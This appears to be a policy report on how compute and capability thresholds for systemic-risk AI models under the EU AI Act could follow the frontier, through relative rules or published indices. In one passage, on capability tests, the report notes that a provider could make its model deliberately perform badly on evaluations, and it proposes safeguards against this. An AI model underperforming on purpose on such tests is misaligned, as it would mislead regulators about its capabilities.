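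The objection is right if the Act's threshold is meant to hold capability or risk constant, but the wording makes more sense if the threshold is meant to hold rank constant. Cheaper hardware is one reason the largest training runs keep growing, so a threshold meant to follow the leading models has to account for falling hardware costs.

### What the AI Act's definition refers to

Article 3(64) of the Act defines the "high-impact capabilities" that place a model in the systemic-risk category as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

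The definition gives no date. It could refer to the most advanced models at any given time, a set that changes over time, or to the most advanced models when legislators wrote the Act. The second reading would fix the standard at about the level of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Heim and Koessler prefer the first reading. They argue that legislators who wanted a fixed standard would have named a date, because providers need to know which models theirs are being compared with. The Commission's questions and answers on the law support this reading by referring to the most advanced models "at that point in time". Article 51(3) is further evidence because it calls for updates so that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art", which a standard tied to the models of 2023 would not need to do.

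International definitions of frontier AI offer a parallel. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare a 2023 definition that referred to "today's most advanced models" with one from the 2024 Seoul summit that dropped "today's" but was otherwise identical. They take the change to mean that the frontier moves as models improve. Different people drafted the AI Act, so this is only weak evidence of what the Act means.

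The first argument for a fixed standard is the word "recorded" in the definition. Once a leading model has shown a capability, that capability stays on record, and any later model that has it still matches the record. A standard that moved with the leading models would also make a model's legal status depend on its rivals. If a competitor released a much better model, an older one could drop out of the definition even though its users and weaknesses had not changed.

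Other parts of the Act use absolute tests. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models individually, presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, regardless of how many users other models have. A provider that contests the compute-based presumption also has to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and showing that better models exist may not be enough.

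The moving set is still the better reading of Article 3(64), because a fixed standard would make the reference to the state of the art nearly redundant. But this reading makes the current threshold harder to justify. A model just above 10^25 FLOP has about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest known model, so compute alone is no longer good evidence that it matches the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler accept that, on their reading, the Commission would need to update the threshold as the frontier moves. The Commission could still designate an older model under a separate provision for models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

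### Whether systemic risk is relative at all

A threshold that moves with the frontier makes sense as a safety policy only if a model's danger depends on how it compares with other models. The danger a bank poses does partly depend on other banks, because its failure does more damage if they can't take over its business.

A model's usefulness to an attacker may not depend on how it compares with other models. Suppose a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Its guidance will be just as useful a year later, after another company has released a better model. A threshold that rose with the frontier would exempt new models with the same ability from the extra duties, even though the danger that justified those duties had not changed.

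Regulators in other safety-critical industries often set absolute limits. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Neither limit loosens when other aircraft or power stations are more dangerous. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide directly whether a risk is acceptable, but would use them to help set capability limits. Under such a capability limit, the compute threshold would have to fall over time unless society adapted fast enough to offset gains in efficiency.

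Once a better model exists, an older one adds little risk only if attackers can get the same help from the better one. If the newest models refuse dangerous requests and an older one does not, attackers have a reason to use the older one. Exempting it from the duty to assess and reduce risks would make this more likely. The risk depends on the most capable model that will help an attacker, and that model may be well behind the frontier.

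Defence provides a better argument for treating risk as relative. Erben and colleagues point out that a once-risky model may stop being risky because other AI models help defend against it. In cybersecurity, a company could use a new model to find and repair every flaw that an older model can exploit. The older model's danger would then depend on how far it lags behind the newer one. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that helps design a vaccine does not manufacture or deliver it.

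Dependence on a model is the closest parallel to banking. Heim and Koessler expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which would make failures more harmful. If thousands of companies ran their operations on one model and it stopped working, the damage would depend on how quickly they could switch to another. For this kind of risk, a model's share of users would be a better measure than its training compute, and a relative threshold would be appropriate.

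Regulators also have a reason to make a threshold follow the frontier even if danger depends on a model's absolute capabilities. Heim and Koessler argue that models beyond the current frontier are the most important to include, because they may have dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen before. Erben and colleagues therefore ask whether the main goal is to learn what is coming or to cover every model at a given level of capability. If the goal is to learn, regulators need to study each new level thoroughly only when models first reach it.

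Raising the threshold with the frontier works as long as the models already studied turn out to be low-risk. Suppose regulators study the first models at 10^26 FLOP, find little danger and raise the threshold to 10^27. Exempting later models at 10^26 then adds little risk, at least until better algorithms make them more capable than the ones regulators studied. But if the first models at 10^26 had given attackers real help, raising the threshold would exempt later models that could give the same help. A threshold that follows the frontier is therefore easiest to defend when regulators check the models it exempts and stop raising it if they find a serious danger.

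Erben and colleagues would deal with dangerous capabilities in smaller models mostly by other means, and lower the threshold only as a last resort. They argue that a lower threshold would cover many older systems and overwhelm the regulator. One alternative is for the Commission to use its power to designate individual models, but it has to find them first. Providers of models below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission on the basis of compute, and as algorithms improve, more of these models can reach the capabilities that the original threshold was meant to catch.

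## Thresholds that move with the largest models

A law can make its threshold follow the frontier automatically by defining it relative to other models. Heim and Koessler contrast this kind of threshold with a fixed number that regulators update. The AI Act uses a fixed number, as did the 2023 US executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. To use a moving threshold, regulators would have to decide which models to compare, how far below the best of them to set the threshold, and where to get the data.

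### Ways to define the line

The simplest design sets the threshold a fixed distance below the largest training run. Heim and Koessler give the example of one order of magnitude below the model with the most training compute at any given time. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold in December 2026 would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Gemini Ultra, the largest model when legislators agreed on the AI Act, would be right at that threshold.

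How far the threshold sits below the largest training run depends on how cautious regulators want to be. A threshold level with the largest run covers only models bigger than any before them. A threshold one order of magnitude lower also covers the current frontier, which Heim and Koessler put at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Lowering it by another order of magnitude adds a safety margin but also covers more models that may turn out to be harmless.

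Regulators could instead cover the N largest models. Epoch AI defines a "frontier model" this way in its database, as one that was among the top 10 by training compute when it came out. An older version used the top 5, so the number is a matter of choice. Erben and colleagues would cover the N largest models in each review period and choose N by studying how many leading developers there are.

A percentile rule covers a set proportion of models. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, suggests covering models that score in the upper percentiles on regularly updated tests, with separate rankings for different types of model. The same rule would work with training compute, for example by covering the top 10% of each year's releases.

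A percentile threshold requires a list of models, and it is difficult to decide which ones belong on it. Based on Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the top 10% would be 32 models if the list included every known model above 10^23 FLOP, but 16 if it included only notable ones. A company could also push its rivals' models above the threshold by releasing many small models, because the top 10% of a longer list includes more models.

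Two other designs use a share of all training compute, as in the bank rules, or scores on capability tests. Each design needs different data:

| Design | Example of a line | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest run | A tenth of the largest run | Compute of the largest model |
| Top N | The 10 largest models | Compute of roughly the N largest models |
| Percentile | The top 10% of the year's releases | A complete list of the models that count, in order |
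| Share of the total | 1.3% of the year's training compute | Total training compute worldwide |
| Capability | The score of a chosen leading model | Test results for many models under the same conditions |

### Comparing test scores instead of compute

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) develops a capability threshold for the AI Act. It is one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre (2025) published to inform how the EU applies the Act.

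They combine the results of several public tests into one score. To set the weights, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of test results that accounts for most of the differences between models. With four tests, the score is the sum of each result multiplied by its weight, minus 5.25. This table works it out for an invented model:

| Test | What it covers | Weight | Model's result | Result × weight |
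|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 | 70% | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | Questions that can take an expert over half an hour | 3.27 | 50% | 1.64 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 | 60% | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

The last column adds up to 6.62, so the invented model scores 1.37. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that reaches its score counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a reference model. GPT-4o scores 0.99, so the invented model is above the threshold.

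Most models would not need every test. In the study's example, a model that scores less than 65% on MMLU-Pro is below the threshold, so its provider can stop testing.

A threshold set at GPT-4o's score is still fixed. It would follow the frontier only through updates, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating both the tests and the threshold every six months. At each update, the threshold should fall between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. The formula can rank the models, but someone still has to decide how many count as most advanced.

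The main advantage of test scores over compute is that they reflect gains from better algorithms and later training. However, tests become less informative as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they thought in 2025 that HumanEval might already be too easy. Developers also can't test a model before they have trained it, so a capability threshold gives regulators less warning than one based on compute.

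### How many models a moving line would cover

Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date. Their median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. By comparison, their medians for the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP imply 48 new models in 2028.

A rough calculation shows why the number is steady. Kumar and Manning assume that models within one order of magnitude of the largest use about 90% of each year's training compute. If developers spread these models evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, their average size is about 40% of the largest. The number of models is then:

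new models within one order of magnitude ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × the largest model's share of the year's training compute)

If the largest model has a 15% share, the result is 15 models. The formula does not include total compute, so the number stays the same as total compute grows, as long as the largest model's share is constant. But that share has varied a lot from year to year, which helps explain the wide interval.

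With the same even spread, a line half an order of magnitude below the largest run, or about a third of its size, would cover roughly 7 or 8 new models a year. A line one and a half orders of magnitude below would cover roughly 22 or 23. A regulator could therefore choose a distance to suit the number of models it can examine.

A top-10 rule gives similar results while the largest models keep growing, but not if they stop. This table assumes 15 new models a year in each order of magnitude:

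| Rule | New models a year if the largest model grows 4.1-fold a year | After two years with no larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest | 15 | 15 |
| Top 10 at release | about 14 | about 4 |
| Top 5 at release | about 10 | about 2 |

When the size of the largest models stops growing, the top 10 fills up with models close to the record. A top-10 rule would then exempt many new models that are nearly as large as the largest one.

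### The bank rule applied to training compute

A bank becomes a G-SIB when its average share of global activity reaches 130 basis points, or 1.3%. Developers used an estimated 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP to train AI models in 2023. Applied literally, the bank rule would have set the 2023 threshold at 1.3% of this total, or about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the EU threshold.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 2023 total (basis points) |
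|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | about 3,700 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | about 1,480 |
| A model at the EU threshold | 1 × 10^25 | about 740 |
| A model at the G-SIB cutoff | 1.8 × 10^24 | 130 |

Training compute is much more concentrated than banking. No bank on the 2026 list reaches 530 basis points (5.3%), while a single model accounted for more than a third of the compute in 2023. The Basel Committee chose 1.3% to suit the distribution of banks, so there is no reason to think it would be the right share for AI. A regulator would have to choose another number based on how compute is distributed across models.

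The threshold would also rise quickly. If total training compute grew 4.1-fold a year after 2023, 1.3% of the total would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The largest known run is only about four times that size, compared with 28 times the threshold in 2023, because the largest known runs have grown more slowly than the assumed total.

A share-of-total rule does have one useful property. The number of models it covers depends less on how dominant the largest model is:

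| Largest model's share of the year's training compute | New models within one order of magnitude of it | New models with at least 1.3% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 26 |
| 15% | 15 | 16 |
| 50% | 4 or 5 | 7 |

These figures assume the same even spread of models as before. When one model dominates, fewer others are close to it in size, but the 1.3% threshold is also much further below it and covers more of the smaller models.

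### Who would supply the figures

Banks have to report their figures to supervisors every year, and the Basel Committee adds them up. AI developers have no worldwide duty to report training compute. The AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission about models above its threshold, but this leaves out smaller models and those that companies offer only outside the EU or use only internally.

The best public substitute is Epoch AI's database, which contained 3,545 models in June 2026. Epoch AI finds them through research papers, news coverage and company announcements. It aims to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months. For some image and video models, it has had to use users' preferences and the developer's computing resources to judge whether the models might exceed 10^25 FLOP.

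Gaps in the data would affect each design differently. If the database missed a fifth of all training compute, a share-of-total line would be a fifth too low, which may be tolerable. Missing small models would make little difference because most of the compute goes into large ones. A line set by the largest run needs only one figure, but any error in that figure shifts the line by the same proportion. Transformer reports that some people think xAI has completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates are closer to 10^26. A line at a tenth of the largest run could therefore be at 10^26 or about 10^25, depending on which estimate the regulator accepted.

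Regulators could check the most important figures themselves. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to calculate training compute:

- number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × proportion of peak speed achieved
- 6 × number of parameters in use × number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula based on parameters gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Earlier research cited by Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and parameter methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most. Comparing the two estimates could easily settle a dispute over whether a model was trained with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but only if the developer gave the regulator the necessary information.

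### Outliers and uneven growth

Suppose the three largest models were trained with 5, 4 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold is a tenth of the largest, or 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. Its rivals' next models are then exempt unless they use at least as much compute as the previous largest model, even though the larger model does not make them any less capable.

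One remedy is to measure from the third-largest model. In this example, the threshold would start at 3 × 10^25 and rise only to 4 × 10^25. Using an average or median of the ten largest models on a logarithmic scale would have a similar effect. The EU similarly classifies people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, so a billionaire's gains do not change who is included.

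A threshold set as a share of total training compute is also less sensitive to outliers than one set as a fraction of the largest run. Suppose the largest model accounts for 15% of the year's training compute, and a company then trains a model with as much compute as all the others combined. The total and the share-of-total threshold would both double, while a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would rise almost sevenfold.

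Erben and colleagues suggest that the threshold follow the overall growth trend of frontier models. A single jump would then affect it less, but it would end up too high if growth slowed. If regulators had assumed 4.5-fold annual growth since Gemini Ultra, a threshold at a tenth of the projected largest model's training compute would now be 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is just under the largest known training run, so the threshold would cover almost no known models. Averaging the compute of models that developers have actually trained is safer than projecting a trend.

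Averaging does not help when a company's best model is smaller than the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this probably happened with GPT-5, because OpenAI focused on additional training of a smaller model. No earlier GPT model had broken the pattern of growth.

If the threshold is close to the frontier, a change like this could leave a company's older model in the category and its more capable replacement outside. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so this may not happen often. When it does, a capability threshold would cover the new model, and the Commission could also designate it individually.

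### Planning and strategic disclosure

Under a moving threshold, a developer can't be sure at the start of training whether its model will be covered. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a training run at two to six months. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model, and that model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer begins a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold of 5 × 10^25. Before the run finishes, a rival releases a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The threshold rises to 10^26 and the developer's model is exempt, even though the developer may already have notified the regulator and prepared its safety tests.

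Surprises of this kind usually favour the developer, because the largest run tends to grow. But a correction could also lower the threshold. If the largest run turned out to be 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25, and a finished model at 5 × 10^25 would become covered. A fixed floor in the law would limit this risk. With a floor of 3 × 10^25, for example, developers of smaller models would know that the compute rule would not apply to them.

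Regulators could also set the line once a year from the previous year's data, so that developers know it in advance, but the line would then always be somewhat out of date. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold in a year, a line that began at a tenth of the largest run ends the year at a forty-fifth of it. At 15 models per order of magnitude, it would then cover new models at a rate of about 25 a year instead of 15. Regulators could offset this by setting the line closer to the largest run at the start, or by updating it every six months.

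Erben and colleagues propose two other ways to make planning easier. Regulators could require a minimum period between threshold changes, or publish a non-binding range of expected future thresholds. The range would cover the two to six months that a training run takes.

Erben and colleagues also worry that leading developers would time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold. Suppose a company has the largest model, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and is about to release several others at 8 × 10^25. It could announce an internal model at 10^27, which would raise the threshold to 10^26 and free the smaller models from the extra duties. Another company might keep quiet about a very large training run so that its rivals' models stay covered.

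The regulator could make the first tactic harder by counting only models that are on the market and whose compute it has checked. The second is harder to prevent without a duty to report, but it would matter less if the threshold depended on several companies' models, since no single company could then move the threshold far.

Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a provider could deliberately make its model do badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect companies to avoid this because a low score would put off customers. They also propose banning training on the test questions, and using the regulator's result if the regulator gets a much better score with the provider's stated method. These safeguards should work fairly well for simple question-and-answer tests, but less well for tests in which the model works through a long task with software tools, because those results depend more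 on the tester's setup.

### Capable models that drop out because others advance

If regulators compare existing models with the frontier each year, most models will soon leave the category. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. A model that sets the record at release falls below the threshold after about 20 months, and the average model that starts above it does so after about 10 months. If 15 new models a year start above the threshold, the regulator would be supervising about 12 at any one time.

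Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models would lose their status when the capability threshold rises. Removing these models keeps the regulator's work manageable, but it would release providers from duties such as tracking serious incidents while people are still using the models. An AI model can lose its status even while it is gaining users, whereas a bank that drops off the G-SIB list has lost some of its share of global activity.

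Measuring each model only at release would solve this problem. Under Epoch AI's definition, for example, a model that was in the top 10 when it came out remains a frontier model. The regulator would have the same number of new models each year, but the total under supervision would grow to about 45 after three years, minus any that providers withdrew.

This does not help with new models that match an older frontier. After two years of growth at the same rate, the largest run would be about 17 times bigger than today's, so a new model the size of today's largest would be below the threshold from release. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, capabilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A purely relative threshold would therefore exempt new models with a dangerous ability at about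 the time many developers could build them.

A rule can exempt a model because better ones are widely available. The US government's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, since rescinded, restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted those less powerful than the best model whose parameters anyone could download, since keeping a weaker model from a foreign buyer achieves little if the buyer can get a better one for free.

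That reasoning suits export controls better than the AI Act's duties. A provider can still reduce the harm its own model does by testing it, fixing its weaknesses and reporting incidents, even if a better model is freely available. The exemption also used a more relevant comparison than a threshold based on the largest training run, because outsiders may not be able to easily download or misuse the largest model.

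A fixed backstop would deal more directly with dangerous abilities. The moving line would determine which models regulators examine by default, and any model that met a fixed criterion, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, would be covered however far it was behind the frontier. To find such models below the moving line, regulators would need at least a short screening test, like the first stage of the tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators adjust an automatic threshold as they learn more about which models are dangerous.

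## Thresholds that rise by a published index

An indexed threshold moves by a formula published in advance. The formula uses a statistic about a whole market or economy, so no single developer sets the threshold, whereas one tied to the largest training run moves whenever one company trains a bigger model. Developers can't know next year's indexed threshold exactly, because nobody has measured the statistic yet, but they know which statistic to watch and how it will change the threshold.

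### The parts of an index

Most indexed thresholds use some version of this formula:

new threshold = original threshold × (latest value of the series ÷ value of the series in the base year)

If a law sets a threshold of 100 when the series stands at 50, the threshold becomes 120 when the series reaches 60. Whoever writes the law has to settle six details:

| Part | What it settles | What a poor choice does |
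|---|---|---|
| Base year | The starting value for every later comparison | An unusually low starting value makes all later thresholds too high |
| Series | The statistic that moves the threshold | The threshold holds the wrong thing constant |
| Averaging period | How many months or years of data go into each value | A short period lets the threshold jump, and a long one makes it lag |
| Adjustment date | When the new number comes out and takes effect | Firms have to plan without knowing the threshold |
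| Rounding | How precise the new number is | Some thresholds move more than the series did |
| Limits on movement | The smallest and largest changes, and whether the threshold can fall | An error in the data passes straight into the law |

The formula calculates each threshold from the base year. A regulator could instead multiply last year's threshold by last year's growth factor, which gives the same result unless the data are later corrected. Suppose a statistics office finds that it overstated one year's growth factor by 10%. The base-year formula removes the error at the next adjustment, but the year-by-year method leaves the threshold permanently 10% too high.

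### A threshold based on Europe's population

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on very large online platforms and search engines, including a yearly assessment of the systemic risks from their services. The duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population.

Article 33 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, ties the threshold to the EU's population. The Commission must adjust the threshold once the population has risen or fallen by at least 5% since 2020 or, after the first adjustment, since the year of the latest one. It does this by delegated act, a legal act that changes non-essential parts of an EU law. The Commission cannot choose the new threshold, which must be 10% of the population in the year of the adjustment, rounded to a whole number of millions.

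Suppose the population starts at 450 million. If it grows to 470 million, a rise of only 4.4%, the threshold stays at 45 million. If it grows to 474 million, a rise of 5.3%, the threshold increases to 47 million.

The European Commission has not yet had to make an adjustment. Its *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) put the population increase at 2.7 million, or about 0.6%. At that pace, the population would take about 40 years to grow by the 5% that triggers an adjustment.

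Like the Basel score, this threshold is a share of a total, but the total is the EU's population, not the platforms' combined users, so growth among platforms doesn't change it. Temu opened its marketplace in the EU in April 2023 and reported about 93.7 million monthly users by October 2024, and the threshold did not change. By November 2025 the European Commission had adopted 25 designation decisions, more than it had estimated before the law passed. It still judged the threshold well calibrated, because the threshold is meant to cover every service with a certain reach, however many there are.

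The Act also keeps services from moving repeatedly in and out of the category. A platform loses its status only after a full year below the threshold, and its duties begin or end four months after the Commission notifies it.

### US merger notices and national output

Companies in the United States must notify the government of a large merger or acquisition and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets the main thresholds at $50 million and $200 million, and has adjusted them since fiscal year 2005 for growth in gross national product (GNP), a measure of national output similar to GDP. The base year ended on 30 September 2003.

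The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the threshold for reporting a deal at $133.9 million from 17 February 2026. This is 2.7 times the original $50 million, a rise of about 4.6% a year. A $100 million deal was above the original threshold but is below the current one. Without the index, companies would have to report deals that were ever smaller relative to the economy.

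The formula comes from a neighbouring provision on company directors. It uses figures from the Department of Commerce and lets the thresholds fall as well as rise. The Federal Trade Commission must publish the new amounts by 31 January. Until 1993 the deadline was 30 October, only a month after the end of the year the figures cover, which probably left too little time to collect them.

The fees that companies pay with these notices follow different rules. Under the U.S. Code, they rise with consumer prices and are rounded to the nearest $5,000. They never fall, and they do not change if the increase is below 1%. The largest fee has risen by about 9%, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million. The same increase would take the smallest fee from $30,000 to about $32,800, but rounding brings it to $35,000, an increase of 17%.

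Rounding would have a much larger effect on a compute threshold if regulators used only whole powers of ten. With growth of 4.5 times a year, the threshold would stay at 10^25 FLOP for about nine months and then jump to 10^26.

### Candidate series for AI

Epoch AI publishes several series that could move an AI threshold. At their recent rates of growth, they would give very different results after three years:

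| Series | Growth factor per year | Threshold after three years | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 | 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.3 × 10^27 | Distance from the frontier |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.6 × 10^26 | Size compared with the supply of new chips |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 10^25 FLOP becomes 3.3 × 10^25 | Hardware cost of reaching the threshold |
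| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5 | $100 million becomes $4.3 billion | Budget compared with the largest |

A regulator that wants to examine the leading models should index its threshold to the trend in training compute. Erben and colleagues conclude that covering a select number of frontier models each year would mean raising the threshold regularly, in line with four- to fivefold annual growth in compute. This would also keep the regulator's caseload roughly steady, as long as developers release about the same number of models in each order of magnitude of training compute.

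None of these series would keep the threshold at a constant level of capability. That would take an index of algorithmic efficiency, and the published estimates of efficiency vary too widely to write into a law.

Choosing training compute as the series still leaves a decision about which models to include. Epoch AI tried several definitions in 2024:

| Models included | Growth factor per year | 10^25 FLOP after three years |
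|---|---|---|
| Top 10 by compute since 2018, with two AlphaGo systems | 3.3 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Top 10 by compute since 2018, without them | 4.2 | 7.4 × 10^26 |
| Top 10 language models since mid-2020 | 5.0 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| All notable language models since mid-2017 | 9.5 | 8.6 × 10^27 |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero played the board game Go, and their developer used most of their training compute to simulate games. Leaving out these two old systems doubles the threshold reached after three years. The last row is so high because language models started small and caught up with the rest of the field, so it is a poor guide to the frontier. Much uncertainty remains even under a single definition. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for its current figure of 5, which puts the threshold between 6.4 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^27.

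Chip performance per dollar grows more slowly, but in bursts. According to Epoch AI, it improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of NVIDIA chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. An index based on these yearly averages would have raised a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^25 and then to 2.3 × 10^25.

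This series also depends on US consumer prices, and the government did not publish a figure for October 2025 because of a shutdown. Epoch AI used the average of November and December for that quarter. A law that used this series would need its own rule for missing data.

### Thresholds in money

Legislators can also base the threshold on training cost. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used the same two figures.

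A threshold set at a fixed amount of money works like a compute threshold indexed to price-performance. If training at 10^25 FLOP cost $30 million in 2025, $100 million bought about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the whole cost falls in proportion to hardware gains, the same $100 million will buy about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP three years later. The compute that a developer can use without crossing the threshold will then have more than tripled without any amendment to the law.

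This suits a legislature that wants to exempt companies with small budgets, but it doesn't keep the threshold near the frontier, because the leading companies' budgets grow much faster. Adjusting for consumer prices would barely help. With inflation of 3% a year, $100 million becomes $109 million after three years, while the largest training runs become about 43 times as expensive.

A threshold indexed to the cost of those runs would keep up with them, but the growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, and now estimates 3.5. After three years, a $100 million threshold would rise to $1.4 billion at the earlier rate and $4.3 billion at the current one.

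Cost is also harder to measure than compute. Developers use a cluster of chips for many purposes over several years, so somebody has to decide how much of its price to assign to each model. Suppose a cluster costs $2 billion and a company uses all of it for three months to train a model. If the company expects the cluster to last four years, the model's share is $125 million. If it expects six years, the share is $83 million, which is below a $100 million threshold.

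Two companies can also pay very different prices for the same amount of compute. In Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. This is partly because Google designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make, while NVIDIA's customers also pay its profit margin. Suppose two identical models each need $50 million of other spending, and the chips cost one developer $60 million and the other $24 million. Only the first model, at $110 million, would exceed the threshold. A cost test is therefore better as an extra condition that spares small developers than as the main measure of a model's importance.

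### How a wrong growth rate compounds

A law can fix the rate of increase in advance, or it can tell regulators to measure growth each year and apply the result. A fixed rate gives developers certainty about future thresholds, but an error in the rate compounds:

threshold compared with the intended level = (assumed growth factor ÷ actual growth factor)^years

A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and rises by a factor of 4.5 a year reaches about 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP after three years. If the frontier grew by a factor of only 3 a year, a threshold that kept pace would be at 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the indexed threshold would be about 3.4 times too high.

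A wrong growth assumption causes a far smaller error in an index based on GDP, like the one the Federal Reserve proposes for bank surcharges. If the formula assumed growth of 5% a year and the economy grew by 3%, the result after three years would be off by about 6%.

| Time | AI threshold (4.5 times assumed, 3 times actual) | GDP threshold (5% assumed, 3% actual) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 times the intended level | 2% too high |
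| 3 years | 3.4 times the intended level | 6% too high |
| 5 years | 7.6 times the intended level | 10% too high |

A factor of 3.4 is about half an order of magnitude. If legislators meant to cover every model within one order of magnitude of the largest, and developers released 15 such models a year, the threshold would miss about 8 of them. After a little under six years, it would overtake the largest model and would no longer cover any models.

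Since 2020, a fixed growth rate would have worked or failed depending on the rate chosen. Epoch AI projected training compute forward from GPT-3, the largest model of May 2020. Fourfold annual growth gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, and fivefold growth gives 8 × 10^25. Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25. But a legislator in 2020 would have had trouble choosing those rates. The data available before GPT-3 suggested annual growth of 3.2 times for notable models and 6.9 times for the top 10, which would have given projections for December 2023 of about 2 × 10^25 and nearly 3 × 10^26, respectively.

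The same rates would have failed over the next three years, when the largest known training run grew only about tenfold.

Growth could slow again when training runs reach their practical maximum length, which Epoch AI expects around 2027. If developers don't make up for this with more chips, growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a threshold that kept rising fivefold a year would be 2.7 times too high after three years.

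### Measured growth and shorter steps

An index based on measured growth corrects itself but always lags. The US merger thresholds use output up to 30 September and take effect in mid-February, four and a half months later. An economy growing by 5% a year adds less than 2% in that time. Training compute growing by a factor of 4.5 a year would increase by about 75%, and a year later it would be almost eight times its level on the measurement date.

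Erben and colleagues suggest adjusting for this in advance. If regulators review the threshold every six months, they should set it high enough to allow for a doubling of training compute, since compute growing fourfold a year doubles in that time.

Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and regulators want the threshold at a tenth of that. They would set it at 10^26 instead of 5 × 10^25. The threshold would be about twice as high as intended for the first few weeks and correct after six months of growth on trend. If annual growth turned out to be threefold, the threshold would be only about 15% too high after those six months. Even if growth stopped, the error would never exceed a factor of two, provided that regulators started again from measured data at the next review.

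Erben and colleagues would base their non-binding projections of future thresholds on growth of four to five times a year. For a threshold now at 10^26 FLOP, the ranges would look like this:

| Time from now | Projected range |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 year | 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 years | 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |

The six-month range is narrow enough to help a developer plan a training run, but it is probably too narrow, because it excludes the possibility that the largest models hardly grow at all, as has apparently happened since early 2025. A range from no change to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP would be less precise but more reliable. A developer planning a model of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would then know that the model might still be covered.

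Averaging over several years would make the index steadier, but the type of average matters when growth is this fast. If the frontier grows by factors of 10, 1.1 and 5 in successive years, it grows 55-fold in total. The ordinary average is about 5.4, which would imply 155-fold growth over the three years. Regulators would need the geometric average, the cube root of 55, which is about 3.8. For GDP, where yearly changes are a few percent, the two averages are almost the same.

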